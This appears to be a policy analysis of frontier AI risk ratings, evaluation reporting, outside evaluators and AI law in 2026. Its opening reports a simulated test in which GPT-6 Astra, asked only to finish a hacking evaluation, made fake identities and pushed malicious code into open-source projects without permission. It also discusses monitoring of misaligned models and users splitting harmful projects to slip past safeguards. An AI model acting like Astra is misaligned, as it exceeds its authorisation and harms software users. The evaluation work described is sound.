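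Something like this attack has appeared in tests. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers asked Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation. Without permission, it created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other software relies on. This happened in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Another language model simulated the whole environment, and the institute had switched off Astra's hacking filters. The result is therefore evidence of what Astra will attempt, but much weaker evidence that real programmers would have accepted the code.

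OpenAI deals with part of the problem when it designs safeguards. Its planning for Astra covers whole campaigns, including attacks on industrial control systems and international finance, and users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across several accounts. Irregular's rule for combining hacking skills could also work across fields if someone decided which combinations were dangerous. But ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testers would have to start from plausible attacks rather than a complete list of combinations.

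### Capability levels are not risk levels

Astra is rated Critical whoever uses it, but what users can get from it depends on their access. OpenAI measured how often Astra completes requests to write exploits with and without Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders more freedom.

| Model | Level in hacking | Requests completed with default access | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
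| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 2.4% | 92% |

With default access, Astra, the model with the higher level, helped less often than the other model. It isn't necessarily safer, because a determined attacker might trick it into helping or steal an approved user's account, and could then do more damage with it. But someone who read the levels as a measure of danger to the public would miss how much that danger depends on access.

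The levels also leave out how a model tends to behave, and the evidence on Astra's behavior is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the forbidden targets, whereas Sol did in more than half of attempts. In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol did.

OpenAI used to rate models with their safeguards in place, and had good reason to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the old approach "deeply confused", because safeguards usually stop a tester who simply asks for something dangerous, which shows little about whether they would stop users who try to get around them. A rating of ability alone is the right starting point for deciding how strong the safeguards must be, as long as the developer also publishes a separate judgement of the risk that remains once they are in place.

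### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A company is supposed to commit to a threshold before it knows how much the threshold will restrict it, but companies have repeatedly changed their rules around the time those rules began to matter. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, two weeks after it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for AI research. In July it narrowed the new threshold for research speed, four months before announcing that it had met that threshold. OpenAI announced a revision of its framework in August, while deciding whether Astra was Critical.

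Anthropic's May change to its upper weapons threshold probably matters most, because substantial help for a state weapons programme is no longer enough to reach it, and a model now has to replace rare experts. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5 falls short of the new threshold, but the model might have been rated higher under the old one.

Developers say they revise their frameworks because they learn what a threshold means only when a model gets near it, and OpenAI had said in advance that it expected to revise its own. Critics suspect that convenience plays a larger part. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company abandons promises when they become inconvenient. For example, it says OpenAI ignored a promise in its 2023 framework to test versions of each model trained for the kind of misuse being evaluated.

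The timing of a revision alone can't show whether a company honestly found a flaw in its definition or wanted to avoid a duty, since in either case it would rewrite the threshold as a model approached it. The direction of the changes is more informative, but it is mixed. The same critic welcomed the 2025 framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old one had barely mentioned. The revisions also haven't always spared the companies an unwelcome rating. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and Anthropic announced that it had met its narrowed threshold.

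A company could remove much of the suspicion by rating each new model under both the old and the new wording for a year after a change. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed a model's rating and, if so, how. This would take little extra work, because the company would already have the test results.

### The case for coarse levels

Levels let a company decide how to respond to a dangerous capability before it has a particular model to sell. The Critical level gave OpenAI a reason to restrict work on Astra in August, before it knew whether the model had reached that level. Without a level, its staff would have had to argue, with a release pending, about how much protection a slightly better score justified.

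Coarse levels are also less sensitive to measurement error. Suppose models' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 points (an average error of about 4 points). A scale with a single boundary would misclassify about 4% of models, while one with a boundary every ten points would misclassify about 35%. Each mistake on the coarse scale is more serious because it changes a whole set of protections, but developers can guard against this by moving a model to the higher level when its score is close to the boundary.

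Outsiders can also understand a level more easily than a set of scores. A company director or legislator who could not interpret a score of 39.0% on recent browser flaws can still ask what the company must do now that a model is rated Critical, and whether the company has done it.

### Scores, risk estimates and written arguments

| Alternative | What it adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | Distances between models and no top level | Someone still has to choose where to act |
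| Numerical risk estimate | Comparison across fields, with safeguards included | Very uncertain inputs |
| Written safety argument | Reasons, and the weak points in them | Length, and no easy comparison |

Irregular's decimal levels and METR's time horizons are continuous scores, so they would have shown the progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI's rating did not. They also let developers add a safety buffer, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends. If a model scores 60 and its developer thinks better elicitation could add 15 points, the developer can act as if the score were 75. Google's alert thresholds similarly trigger a closer look before a model reaches a critical level. But developers can't tell from a score alone which protections a model needs, and a single decimal can look far more precise than the tests behind it.

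*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* argues for replacing categories with quantities, and its authors are developing a tool based on attack trees. An attack tree divides an attack into alternative routes and each route into steps, with a probability for each step. Suppose one route has two steps, with 50% and 20% chances of success, and a second route has a 5% chance overall. The first route works 50% × 20% = 10% of the time. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If a model raises the harder step's chance of success from 20% to 60%, the total rises to 33.5%. The steps can come from different fields, so this method accounts for combinations that separate levels leave out.

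Expected damage is hard to estimate because the inputs are uncertain. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would cause $5 billion of damage, and a model adds two percentage points to each group's chance of success. The model then adds 0.4 successful attacks a year, or $2 billion of expected damage. If the number of groups and the added chance could each be four times too high or too low, the answer lies anywhere between $125 million and $32 billion. A range that wide may not settle whether to release a model, but the calculation shows which number most needs better evidence and lets people disagree about a particular figure instead of about the word "meaningful".

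A written safety argument, or safety case, can include evidence that is hard to quantify. It can explain why a model's failures on one test matter, what the safeguards would catch and how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI's reports on its safeguards partly do this. However, OpenAI publishes only a summary and withholds details that could help attackers, so an outside reader may not be able to find a weak step in the argument. A long argument is also easier to write persuasively than to check, and the company that writes it usually wants to release the model.

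These formats work better alongside levels than in place of them. Google already uses a critical level to decide when a model needs a safety case, so it doesn't have to make one for weaker models. A developer could add the scores behind the level, with their margins of error, and a rough estimate of the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would fit any level of risk, because it does not state how sure the company has to be. Even a rough figure, such as less than a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that the model makes possible, would make that requirement more specific.

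## Who checks the ratings and what must be published

Outsiders can check a reported level only if they know how the developer ran its tests and reached its conclusion. A score of 60% could be reassuring or alarming, depending on what experts score, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability, and whether they set the threshold before seeing the result.

### What readers need to know about a test

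In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a system card earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. Six kinds of detail in the criteria matter most to someone judging a level.

| Detail | Why it matters |
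|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | An early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of harmful biology requests, while an updated version refused them all |
| Elicitation, including tools and computing budget | A tenfold budget improved results on the UK institute's company network by up to 59% |
| Number of questions and runs | Twelve failures in 12 runs are compatible with a 22% success rate |
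| Who the human experts were and what they scored | ProtocolQA's "experts" needed only a little over a year of laboratory experience |
| Thresholds, and whether the developer fixed them beforehand | A developer that has seen the score can pick a threshold just above it |
| A result that would have changed the conclusion | Without one, a developer can explain away any score |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last two with an invented example. A developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill and would lead to more tests. If the model then scores 70%, the developer can't present the result as reassuring.

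The standard covers how tests are reported, not how good they are. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly chosen test, though readers could then see the problem. The standard also applies only to benchmarks, and trials with people would need additional criteria.

### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard, which all three authors had helped to write. The companies could object to their grades. The standard came out after the reports, so none of the companies could have followed it.

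Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. At least one company partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion.

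Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. The improvement showed when SecureBio, which developed the test, used a harder version that required models to mark every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though on the virology test the experts had taken the harder version.

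Small samples also make scores imprecise. Anthropic described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. On that test, a score near 60% is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 77%.

These reports are more than a year and a half old, and practice has since improved in some respects. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives a threshold for each of its four biology tests for the High level, and the number of experts for three of them.

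### Who the outside testers are and who pays them

Developers also let outsiders test their models, because even a complete report can't reveal a mistake the developer didn't notice. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with no commercial interest in the result, but it depends on companies for early access and often has little time. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network the week before OpenAI published the system card, and released its results two weeks afterward.

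Private evaluators can get deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access", with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

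Payment is a harder problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

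Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable personal ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

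METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

In its 186-page August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. Its reasons were that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent much of the harm (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

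Three METR researchers assessed this argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

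The reason for the agreement affects how far it extends to later models. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do much damage, someone has to repeat the assessment for each stronger model. The review covers models as of July 2026, so it offers little reassurance about later ones, such as Claude Mythos 5.2. The conclusion would have been more likely to apply to them if the main reason had been good training or reliable monitoring.

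METR's review was fairly limited. It was based only on the internal version of the risk report, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can see that judgement in full, though the examples behind it remain unpublished.

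METR also reviewed the sections on automated AI research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports, and those reviews follow a similar pattern.

| Review | What METR agreed with | What METR criticised |
|---|---|---|
| May, AI research | Risk was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Risk was low, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
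| November, AI research | Risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews. In the May review, however, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's own evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of planned corrections, so readers can see what outside scrutiny changed.

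Redaction was a bigger problem in November, when Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence behind the assessment of research speed. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The list is less useful than the evidence itself, but readers can see from it how much they are taking on trust.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

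### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but Meta declined when the Code came out.

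Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. They generally have to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. They can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

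New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state amended the act in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that its requirements for safety frameworks, including the definition of catastrophic risk, are now copied from California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the later start date gives developers more time to prepare.

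| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the details | Does it prescribe levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | EU authorities | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | No, but developers must define their own tiers |
| SB 53 | In force | The public, with redactions | No, developers set their own thresholds |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The public, with redactions | No, developers set their own thresholds |

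None of these rules defines "High" or "Critical". California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company therefore takes on less legal risk by making a vague promise than a precise one.

A company can also meet its legal duties with a document separate from its main safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first to write a weaker framework of this kind, with no binding rules on using models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

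### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply. The commitments are voluntary.

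Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved a release. A rating with a vague definition is harder to check. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI's experts broke into two hardened products with Astra's help, but not that two counts as "many" under the rating's definition.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems are too imprecise to verify, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. Her argument applies more to claims about misalignment than to hacking tests, where a working exploit is easy to verify.

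### What to publish and what to withhold

Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Publication also brings in scientists who do not profit from faster development, and lets readers judge the evaluator's work. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was honest, but they could check its interpretation of the evidence themselves.

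Publishing everything would be dangerous, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it, and one about biological weapons could do much more harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the system card what it saw. Anthropic has already done something similar. When METR (2026) reviewed its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, the company let METR read five passages that were missing from the public version.

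Most of what a reader needs to judge a rating is safe to publish because it would not help an attacker. This includes the number of runs, the experts' qualifications, the margin of error and the date when the developer fixed a threshold. Developers can black out the dangerous parts of an example question and still show how difficult it is. Elicitation poses a dilemma because the prompts and tools that bring out a dangerous ability in a test might also help someone misuse the model. A developer could publish the computing budget and the type of tools, but share the exact prompts only with an evaluator.

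Anthropic withheld evidence on research speed because it could help competitors. That reason isn't purely commercial, since faster progress could itself be dangerous, but a company could also use it to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing. METR is free to say whether it considers a redaction justified, which helps protect against this.

### Developers that publish little

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attract much of the criticism partly because they publish enough detail for others to assess. Reed and colleagues chose these three companies' reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their best model, or too little about biology and chemistry to grade.

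In its AI Safety Index from summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only those three of the seven companies it assessed reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. That comparison is well over a year old, and Chinese organisations differ in what they publish. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published a framework with defined limits and test results for a range of models.

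A missing rating is not evidence that a model is safe, and a rule that penalised only alarming results would give developers more reason to report nothing. This is a good argument for requiring every developer of a frontier model to report its tests. EU requirements apply to any company that puts a frontier model on the European market, including Chinese companies.

Outsiders can partly make up for a missing report by testing the model themselves if its weights are public, as those of many Chinese models are. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on tests that included hacking. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat tests of Astra's helpful-only version. Outsiders can usually test a model with public weights only after its release.
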